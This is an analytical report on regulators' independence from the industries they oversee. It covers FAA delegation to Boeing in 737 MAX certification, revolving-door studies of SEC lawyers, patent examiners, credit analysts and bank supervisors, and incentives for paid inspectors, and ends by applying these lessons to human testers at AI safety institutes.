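The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash. It had asked a panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification. The panel concluded that the outcome would probably have been different if the FAA had known more about MCAS. It thought FAA experts would have demanded a formal paper on MCAS's unusual use of the tail, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

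The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) examined the same events in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). DOT OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would therefore not have been enough.

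### Pressure on delegates and on FAA staff

Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 80% of that group had felt it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules, and confusion between their roles as delegates and as Boeing's own experts.

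About a third of Boeing's delegates answered the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. Even if none of the others had felt pressure, about 200 of the 1,500 delegates had, or roughly 14%. The survey cannot show how many of them gave in. Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure, but many of them could still have been afraid to report it.

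The FAA had tried to address this problem before the survey. By 2015 it had opened 13 enforcement investigations into Boeing and found that some delegates were representing the company's interests instead of the agency's. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in the delegate unit from advocating for Boeing. The survey results ten months later suggest that this restriction did not do enough for the engineers below them.

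FAA employees also reported pressure from industry. A contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 of 7,147 responded. Among respondents in the service that certifies aircraft, 56% thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought that the FAA did not delegate appropriately. But 69% of respondents across the aviation safety organization were comfortable reporting safety concerns. The survey followed months of bad publicity about the MAX, which may have made respondents more critical of decisions they had once accepted.

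The staff may have been thinking of disputes like these two. During certification of the Boeing 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee, said FAA managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who decided the batteries needed no enclosure. After battery incidents involving fire and smoke on two aircraft in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a steel container.

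The other dispute was about the cable that moves the rudder on the 737 MAX, which fragments from an exploding engine might cut. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, opposed how the agency proposed to accept the design, but managers overruled them. Managers may legitimately disagree with specialists, and no accident has proved these specialists right. However, the House investigators found no persuasive written answer to the objections, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the managers had good technical reasons or wanted to accommodate Boeing.

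### Bias and lost technical capacity

The best evidence of bias among delegates is the 2013 decision about wording, in which a delegate approved a plan intended to avoid additional scrutiny. But the delegate could have considered the description accurate, because MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system.

The delegates who questioned MCAS in 2015 and 2016 do not seem biased, since they identified the weaknesses that later mattered and raised them with colleagues. When those colleagues explained the concerns away, the delegates didn't go to the FAA, which the system neither required nor made easy. Fear of their employer may also have played a part, but it's unclear from the emails how much. Paying these engineers from public funds would have removed one reason for staying silent, but it would not have created a route for them to raise concerns with the FAA.

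The FAA's lack of technical capacity is easier to document. According to the international review, the office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That is about one engineer for every 62 delegates. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, and some were new to the work. The reviewers suspected FAA engineers lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved.

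Delegation can cause this loss of capacity as well as compensate for it. Engineers who rarely examine new systems themselves get less practice at spotting flaws in someone else's examination. A regulator also needs to understand a system to decide whether to delegate its review. The FAA treated MCAS as a minor modification largely because it knew so little about the system, and so it delegated a review that it should have kept under its own policy.

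More engineers would not have solved every problem. In the rudder dispute, the FAA had the expertise, but its managers decided against its experts' advice. FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign but did not pass the information on within the agency.

The MAX case also can't show how well delegation works in general, because the House committee examined only Boeing's delegate unit, although other manufacturers use delegates heavily. The international reviewers noted that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept some of the certification plans itself, which did not appear to be common elsewhere. So some of the failure may be due to how much authority the FAA gave Boeing, rather than to delegation itself.

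### Reforms after the crashes

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual delegates whom aircraft makers select, and makes it unlawful for a company's supervisors to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, a rule that would have covered MCAS. Before the FAA delegates findings about critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. These provisions address specific failures in the MAX certification.

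Section 103 of the Act also created an expert panel to review delegation and safety culture, as Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024) explains. According to its report, which the FAA released in February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and other employees. Delegates were among those who doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Koenig (2024) adds that Boeing's safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused employees.

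Boeing had already reorganized the management of its delegates, which the panel thought reduced the opportunities for interference, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). But the company could still retaliate through a delegate's salary or through the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. A law against interference offers limited protection here, because a disappointing raise is easy to explain in other ways and the delegate may never learn the real reason.

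In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA counted 53 recommendations, of which 44 were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all of them. It also accepted 14 earlier recommendations from DOT OIG, which doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify the next high-risk problem.

### The door plug and the return of delegation

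On January 5, 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. This was a production error, whereas the MCAS failure began with the design.

The Alaska Airlines accident is weak evidence against delegation, because the FAA's own inspectors, not Boeing's delegates, issued the plane's airworthiness certificate. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for every 737 MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and did not begin letting Boeing issue them again until September 2025. Cabin lining covered the spot where the bolts were missing, so an inspector looking at the finished aircraft had little chance of noticing, whether he worked for the FAA or Boeing.

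The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 planes a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines over alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Among other things, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off on a MAX that the delegate considered non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If that is right, pressure on delegates continued after Congress had made interference unlawful, though in this case the delegate had identified the problem.

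The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization in May 2025 for three years. That September, it began letting the company issue airworthiness certificates again, in stages. Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" regardless of who issued the certificates, and let Boeing issue all of them for both models from July 20, 2026. By then, the production limit had risen to 47 a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

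Having the FAA and Boeing's delegates inspect planes in alternating weeks is a better test of bias than most regulators run. The same factory produces the planes throughout, so a large difference in findings would suggest that one group was more lenient. But Boeing's delegates knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff, and may have been more careful, or freer from pressure, than they will be once the comparison ends. The comparison also can't reveal defects that both groups miss, and the FAA's inspectors did miss the bolts. Occasional unannounced weeks of FAA inspection after the comparison ends would keep some of the test's value.

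FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the change by saying that inspectors could now spend more time finding risks earlier in production. The door-plug accident supports this point, since an inspector might have caught the error while the panel was still exposed.

The FAA approves designs differently now than it did in 2016. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety, human factors and other new or critical areas. The review took almost a decade, including time for Boeing to redesign parts such as the engine anti-ice system. The 737-10 and the 777-9 still face approval work, and Boeing has appointed Doug Ackerman to review its certification processes, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

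Manufacturers can still influence the FAA when it does the work itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation point to the safety record. Shortly before the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. Delegation was in use throughout and expanded later in the period.

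The American record shows that delegation does not make flying generally dangerous. It is weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safe, because better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the number of deaths. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though American regulators had approved the design. Accidents are so rare that a flaw in certification can go undetected for years.

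The other defense is that the FAA cannot afford to replace the delegates' expertise. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of Boeing's 1,500 delegates spends a quarter of their time on FAA work. Replacing them would take 375 full-time engineers, about 16 times as many as the FAA's Boeing office had. If each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be about $94 million a year. Boeing's gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018, so a levy on manufacturers could cover this. Recruiting the engineers would probably be harder than paying them. Most people with the right knowledge would have to come from Boeing, and they would slowly lose touch with its designs after leaving.

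The MAX case supports this argument about expertise better than the safety record does. Delegates inside Boeing asked the right questions about MCAS at least two years before the first crash, while the FAA's engineers knew too little to ask them. Government staff working from the documents Boeing chose to send might never have thought to ask. Delegation can work only if the FAA hears such questions directly from the delegates and has enough experienced engineers of its own to recognize which ones matter.

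## The SEC and lawyers who leave for industry

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces US securities law. Its lawyers are public employees, unlike Boeing's delegates, but many later join law firms that defend companies against the SEC. Economists have examined whether the prospect of these jobs changes how the lawyers handle cases, and have run similar studies of patent examiners, credit analysts and bank supervisors.

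### Where the SEC's money comes from

The securities industry pays for the SEC but gains little leverage over it by doing so. Exchanges pay a fee on the value of the securities sold on them, and generally pass the cost on to brokers and investors. Congress decides how much the SEC may spend each year, and the SEC then sets the fee rate to bring in roughly that amount. So a busy year on the stock market doesn't give the agency more to spend, and a firm that dislikes an investigation can't withhold payment.

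Unlike drug companies, the securities industry gets no negotiated promises in return for its fees. It can still lobby Congress to cut the SEC's budget. A cut would save taxpayers almost nothing, because the fees offset the appropriation, but legislators who want weaker enforcement might make one anyway. Disputes about the SEC's independence from industry focus more on its staff and where they hope to work next.

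### Two theories of career incentives

At a Senate hearing in 2009, the future SEC chairman Mary Schapiro worried about employees who join a firm and leave "everybody to wonder whether they showed some favor to that firm". *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls this the rent-seeking hypothesis. The hypothesis is that officials go easy on possible employers, or neglect their cases to build up contacts, because they expect industry to pay for favors and influence.

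The human capital hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the prospect of a private job makes officials tougher while they remain in public service. If industry pays for expertise, an ambitious official will master the rules and pursue hard cases to demonstrate hers.

A simple model that Kempf (2017) uses in *The Job Rating Game* to study credit analysts helps to explain why theory alone can't settle the matter. An analyst earns a fixed salary and has a probability p of getting a better job, which would be worth ΔU to her over her lifetime. Effort e raises that probability but costs her C(e), so she chooses the level of effort that maximizes

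salary + p(e) × ΔU − C(e).

An SEC lawyer who wants a job in industry works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals what it adds to her prospects, or C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔU, where p(e) is her chance of getting the job and ΔU is what she gains by switching. If employers reward effort, a larger gain leads her to work harder. But the same equation describes rent seeking if e stands for leniency and C(e) for the risk of getting caught. Higher pay in industry strengthens whichever behavior employers reward, so we can't infer the direction of the bias from the size of the pay gap.

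### Tough lawyers at the SEC

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When the researchers stopped collecting data, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms, and 11% had gone elsewhere.

The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive takes more evidence than charging a company, and it can antagonize someone with influence over a lawyer's next job. The researchers did not use court victories as a measure because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that either side gave way. The analysis controlled for the company's size and finances, the severity of the misconduct, press coverage,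 and the lawyer's experience and law school.

Overall, the lawyers who left for law firms had treated defendants much as their colleagues did. They collected more money in cases that produced any, but the other measures showed no difference. A clearer pattern emerged when the researchers counted how often each law firm had defended clients against the SEC in their sample. An increase of one case, roughly the difference between the median leaver's new firm and the 75th percentile, was associated with 28% more money, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The firms that specialize in SEC defense therefore seem to have hired the toughest lawyers, whereas the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts that they would have hired the gentlest, because they have the most use for influence inside the SEC.

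The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The finding about chief executives narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The finding about money is no longer significant if one ranks the law firms by prestige instead of by number of SEC cases.

Specialist firms may also have hired the ablest lawyers, who would have been tough even without the prospect of an outside job. The researchers tried to account for ability using Ivy League degrees and the number of past cases, but these are crude measures. They argue that which explanation is right matters little for policy, since the SEC gets tougher enforcement either way. It would matter if the SEC considered closing the revolving door. Current lawyers would slacken if outside jobs motivate them, whereas if the jobs only attract able people to the agency, the harm would come later, as the SEC recruited fewer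 of them.

The study also contains some signs of leniency. The link between joining a specialist firm and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, where it is easiest to build influence with senior officials. Departing lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year, although a comparison of 15 lawyers' final cases with their earlier ones found no difference. Defendants paid less when their law firms employed many former SEC lawyers, which suggests that lawyers use their influence after leaving the SEC rather than doing favors beforehand.

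Each of these signs of leniency appeared in only one of the three measures of toughness. The researchers applied all three measures to six situations in which the temptation should be strongest, and chance alone could produce one or two positive results among those 18 comparisons. The signs are worth following up, but they don't overturn the main result.

### What the SEC study could not see

The data cover only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do more for its client by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish a list of the investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by studying scandals that had attracted heavy press coverage, where the agency could hardly avoid bringing charges. If lawyers normally showed leniency by dropping cases, those who couldn't do so might have sought milder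 penalties instead. The researchers found no sign of this, but the test is indirect.

Critics' best-known examples concern this earlier stage. *Revolving Regulators*, a 2011 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), points to cases in which the SEC's inspector general thought the revolving door had helped stave off enforcement. They include matters involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. An average over 284 cases that the SEC brought can't rule out a few serious failures to bring others.

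Comparing staff with different career plans also misses any bias they share. If everyone at an agency has absorbed defense lawyers' view of what counts as a reasonable penalty, the comparison won't reveal it. The SEC hires heavily from the firms that defend companies. Of the cases for which the researchers could find a lawyer's earlier career, 72% involved someone from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither tougher nor gentler than the rest. But an article in ProMarket found almost no movement between SEC enforcement and the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the enforcement lawyers it identified from 2015 had left for traditional work of that kind, and only five of those from 2019 had done it before.

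According to *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), research on whether staff departures have weakened the SEC is inconclusive. That seems right for the agency as a whole, but for trial lawyers in cases already under way, the evidence leans towards the human capital hypothesis.

### Favors to a future employer

No lawyer in the SEC study joined a firm he had faced in one of the study's cases, so the study couldn't test for the most obvious kind of favor, going easy on a future employer. Patent examiners provide a much better test. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Most inventors hire a law firm to argue their case, and these firms like to recruit former examiners. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

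Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners' later jobs. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within small technical units, so an examiner can't pick the easy ones from a favorite firm. Examiners also handle applications from many firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore compare how an examiner treated her future employer and other firms, adjusting for how well that employer did with other examiners.

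Examiners approved about 63% of all applications. After these adjustments, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to approve an application from a firm that later hired them. They were also five percentage points more likely to approve one from another law firm in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. An examiner looking for work in that area would probably have considered those firms too.

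The findings fit poorly with the innocent explanation that examiners noticed which firms filed good applications and then went to work for them. If that were the reason, the patents should have been at least as good as others, but later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Citations are a common, if rough, measure of an invention's importance. The advantage was also larger when firms were hiring, averaging 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones, and an examiner's admiration for a firm's work shouldn't depend on the job market.

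The researchers also looked at where examiners had gone to college, because people often want to work near there. Examiners who later joined law firms approved more applications from firms close to their old college. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation. Examiners also narrowed patents less for future employers. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualifications to a patent's broadest claim, but examiners added 12 to 14 fewer for a future employer. This result is less certain because the text data contained errors that the researchers couldn't fix.

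Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may simply avoid annoying people she is about to ask for a job, which requires no corrupt bargain. They also caution that their findings don't by themselves justify restricting later employment, which could discourage good people from becoming examiners.

Analysts at credit rating agencies, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, show a weaker form of the same behavior. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, which should also have risen if the companies' finances had really improved. The departing analysts' ratings of their future employers rose relative to these benchmarks, but their ratings of other companies did not. The inflated ratings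 were also less informative about the companies' credit, as measured by market prices. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the inflation at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings, which they consider modest.

### Employers who reward accuracy

Another study covers analysts at Moody's who rated securitized debt, which packages mortgages and other loans into securities. Investment banks arrange these deals and often hire the people who rate them. Kempf (2019), summarizing the journal version of *The Job Rating Game*, describes the careers of 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally.

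Ratings have an advantage over SEC penalties for this kind of research because researchers can later check whether they were right. A separate team at Moody's adjusts ratings after the original analyst has finished, so Kempf could treat large corrections as a sign of poor initial work. She compared analysts who rated the same type of security at the same time. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. The result held when she measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses.

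Optimistic ratings improved an analyst's chances of a job at a bank whose deals she had been optimistic about, but not her chances of a bank job in general. The human capital and rent-seeking hypotheses were therefore both partly right about the same analysts. Kempf (2017) thinks the incentive to be accurate was stronger, because analysts were almost four times more likely to move in the near future to a bank whose products they weren't rating than to one whose products they were. Even the banks that hired analysts after recent dealings with them gave accuracy more weight than optimism.

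Accurate analysts might just be cleverer than their colleagues, and the prospect of a job might not have changed how hard they worked. To test for an effect on effort, Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances of leaving changed. She used shifts in the banks' demand for staff and, separately, departures among colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security. Both methods imply that accuracy improved by about 40% when the likelihood of a bank job rose by one standard deviation. This is better evidence that outside jobs encourage effort than the SEC study provides, although a colleague's departure could affect an analyst in other ways, such as by changing her workload.

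Many ratings of securitized debt from the years before the financial crisis turned out to be badly inflated. Kempf measures analysts' accuracy relative to their colleagues, so the most accurate analyst may still have been too generous if the whole department was. Her results make it less likely that ambitious individuals caused the inflation, but they don't show that Moody's as a whole was independent.

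The patent data show a similar mix of good work and favoritism. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, but those they granted to their future employers received far fewer. An agency that judged these examiners by their overall record would probably rate them among its better staff and miss the favoritism.

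### Bank supervisors and complicated rules

Research on bank supervisors also suggests, though less firmly, that regulators don't win industry jobs by doing favors. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators over a 25-year period. Slightly more of them left for the private sector in the places and periods where their agency was enforcing the rules strictly. If supervisors won jobs by going easy on banks, fewer should have left under those conditions. The number of people joining the agencies also rose at those times, by much more than the number leaving.

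Totals like these can't show whether a particular supervisor did a favor for a particular bank. Strict enforcement also makes banks want more people who understand the rules, so more supervisors could leave even if the lenient ones got the best offers. The researchers call the evidence "admittedly naïve".

They think it fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to industry. Consistent with this, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies more broadly appoint 10% to 29% more former regulators after a one-standard-deviation increase in the regulation they face. If officials profit from complexity, they have a reason to favor elaborate rules or heavy enforcement whether or not the public benefits. Tough enforcement therefore doesn't prove independence, and the SEC study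 does not measure whether the penalties were correct.

The bank data also show that an agency can lose experience when its staff can easily leave for industry. About 88% of the people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years earlier than others, a large difference given that the median stay is six years. An agency may get excellent work from ambitious people but still lose them soon after they have learned the job.

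### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how officials treat companies in general from how they treat one future employer. The SEC and bank studies mainly measured general strictness. The patent study and the study of analysts who joined companies they had rated looked for special treatment. Kempf (2017) noticed that studies of people who dealt directly with their future employer tend to find favoritism, while other studies tend to find benefits. Her data support this explanation particularly well because she found both effects among people with the same job at the same agency.

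The employer's interest in the decision probably explains the difference. A law firm that files a patent application wants the examiner to grant it. A firm that specializes in SEC defense has no such stake in a case against another firm's client, and a tough SEC may even bring it business. It is therefore free to hire whoever is best at the work.

How much one person controls the decision may also matter, since an official who can't deliver a favor can't trade it for a job. Patent examiners decide largely alone. Junior examiners need a supervisor's approval, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp. SEC cases involved a court and, on average, more than two of the agency's lawyers.

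The visibility of an official's work can encourage either skilled work or favors. An official gains a reputation for skill only if employers can see her work, while a favor is safest when only its beneficiary can recognize it. The law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter from the patent office, but it takes years for low citation counts to reveal that a patent is weak. SEC cases are public from the start, and another team can correct a rating on securitized debt.

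The evidence about visibility and individual control is weaker than the evidence about the employer's interest, because it comes from comparing a few occupations that also differ in many other ways. In the SEC study, neither heavy press coverage nor the size of the legal team consistently affected how lawyers who later joined law firms behaved.

### A model evaluator with few possible employers

For AI model testers, the employer's interest in the decision is the most worrying of these factors. An SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms that she has never faced. Frontier developers are few, and an AI safety institute tries to test models from most of them. Suppose five developers do most of the hiring and a tester has worked on models from four of them. She will have judged her next employer's products unless she joins the fifth or works outside the frontier companies.

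About half of the Moody's analysts who moved to prestigious banks joined one whose deals they had personally rated. The share could easily be higher among AI testers. Kempf (2019) argues that barring analysts only from entities they have recently rated would damage their motivation less than a broad ban. But for a tester who has worked on nearly every frontier model, the narrow rule would amount to a broad ban on jobs at frontier AI companies.

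People with several possible employers can still be tempted to go easy on them. Patent examiners were lenient towards the firm that later hired them and also towards firms that might have. The effect on nearby firms was more than half as large as the effect on the firm that hired them. A tester who doesn't know which developer will offer her a job could likewise be a little lenient with all of them. A comparison between companies would then find no favoritism, because she would have treated them all the same.

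Unlike patent law firms, AI developers need people who can find dangerous abilities and broken safeguards before outsiders do, so the human capital hypothesis is plausible for technical staff. It is less plausible for senior officials whom companies value for their government contacts. Defendants whose law firms employed many SEC alumni received lower penalties, which is only suggestive evidence but is a reason to look at senior departures separately.

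Whether skill helps a tester's career also depends on who can see the work. If an institute sends detailed results only to the company that made the model, only that company can reward good work, and it has the most to gain from a gentle report. Publishing methods and findings would let other developers, universities and independent evaluators recognize a talented tester. The American center's decision to stop publishing research therefore hurts public trust and also leaves its staff with fewer ways to build a reputation through rigorous work. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but an institute could often describe how it reached a conclusion without giving instructions for misuse.

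Several people usually contribute to a testing report, which makes it hard for one of them to do a company a deliberate favor. But a team may have only one specialist in virology or in a particular kind of cyberattack, and she may decide alone when to stop testing. Her colleagues can check a calculation much more easily than that decision. A second specialist, perhaps from another institute, could repeat a sample of the tests, which would reduce the first specialist's control and expose any gaps she hadn't explained.

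The career studies suggest watching for two opposite biases among testers. Most may usually work carefully but still give a likely employer the benefit of the doubt when results are ambiguous. Others may favor testing requirements so elaborate that companies need to hire people like them. A strict report could come from good judgement or from a tester's career interest in complex requirements, so an institute can't check its independence by counting how often it criticizes developers.

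The design that Cornaggia and colleagues used for credit ratings would suit AI testing better. When two evaluators examine the same model, researchers can check whether the gap between their conclusions widens in a developer's favor before a tester leaves to work for that developer. There are too few testers and major models for this to give a clear answer quickly. Institutes could still make the comparison possible by recording who made each important judgement, including each decision to end a test, and keeping those records after people leave.

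## Auditors, rating agencies and supervisors paid by those they judge

Companies usually hire and pay their own auditors, so a private auditor needs the industry's business now, whereas an SEC lawyer may hope that the industry she polices will hire her in a few years. Some public supervisors also depend on fees from the firms they oversee, and have competed with other agencies to oversee them.

### What an honest report costs the inspector

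Suppose an inspector finds that a client has failed a test. She can report the failure or pass the client anyway. If she cares only about money, she will give a false pass when

(p − q) × V + b > d × F.

The left side is what she gains from a false pass. The client hires her again with probability p after a pass and q after a failure, and its future business would earn her a profit of V. The client also withholds b, part of this year's fee, unless it likes the report. The right side is her expected penalty, the probability d that somebody discovers the false pass multiplied by F, the cost to her in fines and lost work.

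Suppose a client rehires its auditor 90% of the time after a pass and 30% of the time after a failure, and its future business is worth $50,000 to her. Honestly reporting a failure then costs her $30,000 in expected profit, plus $5,000 of this year's fee. If she has a 2% chance of being caught lying and would lose $200,000, the expected penalty is $4,000, so a false pass leaves her $31,000 better off on average.

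Three reforms would change this calculation. Under random assignment, a lottery picks the inspector each time, so her report doesn't affect whether she gets the client again (p = q). Fixed pay reduces b to zero. With re-checks, someone else repeats a sample of her tests without warning, which raises the chance of discovery, here to 20%.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | Net gain from lying |
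|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $35,000 | $4,000 | $31,000 |
| Fixed pay only | $30,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 |
| Random assignment only | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Random assignment and fixed pay | $0 | $4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Re-checks only | $35,000 | $40,000 | −$5,000 |
| All three | $0 | $40,000 | −$40,000 |

Fixed pay alone does little, because most of the pressure comes from future business. Re-checks alone are just enough to deter lying for this client. But if the client's future business were worth $100,000, lying would again be profitable, by $25,000. Re-checks alone therefore work least well for the biggest clients.

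Re-checks also make bribery more expensive. Even an inspector with fixed pay and random assignments would lie for a bribe of just over $4,000 if no one re-checked her work. Re-checks raise that to more than $40,000, though a client might still pay it if failing the test would cost it millions.

Real inspectors don't care only about money, and some give false passes because they misjudged the client. The prospect of a re-check is better at deterring lies than preventing honest mistakes, although the re-check itself can reveal either. The penalty also deters nobody if the regulator never imposes it.

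### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested these reforms together on real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could withdraw its certification for inaccurate reports.

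*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules for two years from 2009 and left the other 240 under the old ones. They assigned each plant in the first group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also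 paid auditors for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, while the average stayed at 45,000.

To check how accurate audits were under the old rules, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other 240 plants near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator.

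Auditors under the old rules often reported false readings. For particulates, an air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges found 59% of readings above the limit, while the auditors reported 7%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for some plants whose real pollution was much lower. An auditor favoring a plant would have no reason to exaggerate its pollution, but one who invented readings to save money might. Cost-cutting as well as leniency therefore seems to have made the old reports unreliable.

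Under the new rules, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

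Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were real.

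The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

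### What the experiment can and can't separate

Because the researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random, we can be fairly confident that the reforms as a whole caused the improvement. We can't tell how much each part contributed, because the new rules combined randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks for every plant. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. Central payment alone, for example, wouldn't stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor.

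The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because other changes at those plants between the two years could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improve accuracy, since auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate late in the experiment, after colleges had re-checked their work.

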